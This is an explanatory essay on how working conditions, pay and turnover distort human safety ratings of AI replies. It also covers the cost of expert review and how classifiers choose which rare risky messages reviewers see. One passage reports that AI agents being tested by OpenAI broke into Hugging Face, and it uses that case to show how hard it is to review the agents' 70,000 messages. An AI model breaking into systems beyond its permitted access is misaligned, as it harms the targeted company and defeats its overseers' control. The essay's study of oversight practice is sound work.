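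Reviewers also have to trust the company that recruits them with their personal data. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes at least seven class actions against Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers. The plaintiffs allege that a breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots from contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims and says it complies with the law.

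### How working conditions affect the ratings

In the union survey, 69% of workers had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Under that rule, someone on $14 an hour who spends ten minutes doing a five-minute task carefully earns $7 an hour for that work.

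Workers at Sama told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves about two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, which leaves nearly eight. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Reading 1,000 words at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so at the pace the workers described, they would have had to skim the longer passages.

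Time limits can also change which items get judged. A third of the workers in the union survey said they frequently skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. If they mostly skip long conversations, the remaining sample is too easy, and a model that goes wrong after thirty messages looks safer than it is.

Lack of training leads to guessing. According to the survey's summary, 87% of workers regularly had tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure apparently counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including people for whom it happened about once a month. It happened several times a week or more for 46% of workers, which is a more informative figure.

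Even random guesses can roughly halve the measured agreement between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers would have a kappa of 0.60 if they judged every reply properly, but each guesses on a random 30% of replies while still calling the same overall share unsafe. Both judge properly on only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of replies, so kappa falls to 0.60 × 0.49, or about 0.29. A developer could mistake the low kappa for a deep difference of opinion. Adding reviewers would average out random guesses, but real guesses often lean the same way. For example, hurried reviewers with no medical training will tend to pass an answer that sounds confident.

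Quality targets can make this worse. GlobalLogic expected some reviewers to reach 97% accuracy while restricting the questions they could ask each other. Even reviewers who judge separately need somewhere to ask what a rule means, or each has to invent one. One Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous, and the documents contain no reply. A 97% target makes sense for checking plain facts, but on subjective items it mainly rewards reviewers for predicting what the checker will say, since even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

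Payment rules can bias a test of a model's safety more directly. A former worker for the platform Outlier said reviewers had two hours to provoke a model into breaking its rules and earned nothing if they didn't succeed. This gives reviewers a reason to report a doubtful reply as a broken rule. If the platform also discards the expired tasks, the developer loses the evidence that the model kept to its rules.

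Fatigue is harder to trace. One of the Sama workers said that by Friday he was disturbed from thinking about what he had read during the week. Reviewers in that state might judge more harshly, or become so used to abuse that they overlook milder insults. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had witnessed online abuse were less likely than others to call comments toxic, although that doesn't prove that exposure changed their judgement. A developer can test for fatigue by giving reviewers some of Monday's items again on Friday, provided they don't remember their first answers.

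A reviewer who can't finish in time may also paste the reply into a chatbot and copy its verdict. It is hard to count how many do this, because they have good reason to hide it. If two of three reviewers use the same chatbot, they will outvote the third, and agreement on the panel may rise. The developer would then mistake the chatbot's opinions for human ones. Model graders tested against such labels would look better than they are, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where reviewers had openly seen a model's suggestions.

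Staff turnover makes results from different months hard to compare. Workers in the union survey had been with their employer for a median of one year. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a better-paid communications expert whose client, a leading AI laboratory, sharply cut the time for each task. The project's workforce tripled over the same period, so at least two thirds of the reviewers were new. If the original reviewers called 10% of replies unsafe and the newcomers 16%, the overall rate would rise to 14% even if the model had not changed. Having every newcomer judge the same set of older replies would reveal the difference.

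Most of this evidence comes from workers' own accounts, which describe the pressure well but can't show how many wrong labels it caused. A developer could measure that by giving two groups of similar reviewers the same 200 replies, allowing one group two minutes per reply and the other ten, and comparing both sets of labels with a specialist's.

### What one expert review costs

In the Stanford review of mental-health replies, three psychiatrists each judged 360 replies. Jafari and colleagues don't report the cost, so this estimate assumes four minutes per judgement and pay of $200 an hour. The work would then take 360 × 3 × 4 = 4,320 minutes, or 72 hours, and cost $14,400.

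Advertised pay for other specialists suggests that $200 is plausible. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. The table shows what 72 hours would cost at different rates:

| Reviewers | Hourly rate | Cost of 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, median in the union survey | $15 | $1,080 |
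| Google's raters, top of the Guardian's range | $21 | $1,512 |
| Psychiatrists, assumed rate | $200 | $14,400 |
| Attorneys, advertised rate | $400 | $28,800 |

An advertised rate may be more than most reviewers receive, but the developer also pays the contractor's charges. At Sama, the contract price was six to nine times what the workers took home. The ratio is probably much smaller for a lawyer paid $400 an hour.

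Some reviewers earn even less for their time than the low rates in the table suggest. Workers in the union survey had a median of 29 paid hours a week, and 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, usually without pay. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns an average of $11.76 an hour.

A thorough review costs more than $14,400. The 90-minute calibration session adds four and a half hours, or $900. The Stanford ratings suggest that a panel would need about nine psychiatrists for its average scores to be highly reliable, which would triple the 72 hours to 216 and raise the cost to $43,200. The developer would have to pay again for each new model. A large AI company can afford this, but a charity that wants to check a chatbot before recommending it may not be able to. Cheaper reviewers would save money on questions of tone or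 layout. On questions that need a psychiatrist, paying reviewers the survey's median wage instead would save $13,320 but could produce useless labels.

### Rare messages and large volumes

Even with money for more reviewers, a company still needs a way to find the messages worth reviewing. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Reviewers reading at random would need about 200,000 messages to find 100 of these. At ten seconds each, that would take 556 hours, mostly spent on messages about recipes, homework and computer code. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, so finding 100 would take about a million. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

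A classifier therefore has to choose what people see. OpenAI notes that a classifier which finds a useful share of dangerous conversations will also flag harmless ones. Suppose that 500 of a million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. These invented settings show the choice:

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 500 that it catches | 60% | 90% |
| Share of harmless messages that it flags | 0.1% | 2% |
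| Messages for people to read | about 1,300 | about 20,400 |
| Share of those with real signs | 23% | 2.2% |
| Messages with real signs that nobody reads | 200 | 50 |

Reviewers can correct the false alarms, but they never see the messages the classifier misses. Finding those by chance is even harder than finding the original 500. Under the strict setting, someone would have to read about 5,000 unflagged messages to find one.

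The missed messages probably also differ from the flagged ones. A classifier will catch "I want to kill myself" more easily than a remark about giving away a pet. If reviewers judge only ChatGPT's replies to flagged messages, they may find that it responds well, while it keeps failing people who hint at their intentions. The developer could find some of these failures by reading a sample of messages that scored just below the threshold, or by following up complaints from users and their families. It couldn't use either to calculate how often the model fails, because neither is a random sample.

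Investigators of a single incident can face the same difficulty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading them all once, at one minute each, would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work. Three independent readings would take about 3,500 hours. Thirty people could divide them up and finish sooner, but each would see only a thirtieth of the material and might miss a plan that ran through hundreds of messages. Investigators have to search for suspicious passages or use a model to select them, so their conclusions depend partly on which passages are selected.

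### Material that few people can review

Some material can go to only a few reviewers, however large the budget. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to possess in many countries, and a developer can't freely share a suicidal user's private conversation or working instructions for a weapon. The people allowed to see such material may all belong to one team with the same training, so they are more likely to make the same errors, and few outsiders can check their work.

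Adding reviewers also exposes more people to the material. Five people judge a description of torture more reliably than one, but all five have to read it. Developers can reduce this exposure by asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If reviewers disagreed as often as the HealthBench physicians did, the average item would need 2.2 readings instead of three, though mistakes that the first two share would go unnoticed.

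Limits on exposure slow the work. In the 360-reply example, each reviewer has 24 hours of reading, which would take 24 working days at a limit of one hour a day. A developer would have to allow for that time before a release. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for the contractor Accenture, proposed in the union survey that nobody should work with sensitive content for more than six months to a year before being moved to other work at the same pay. This would protect reviewers better than a consent form. It would also replace the whole panel at least once a year, so the developer would need to keep training new people and checking that they apply the rules the same way as those who left.
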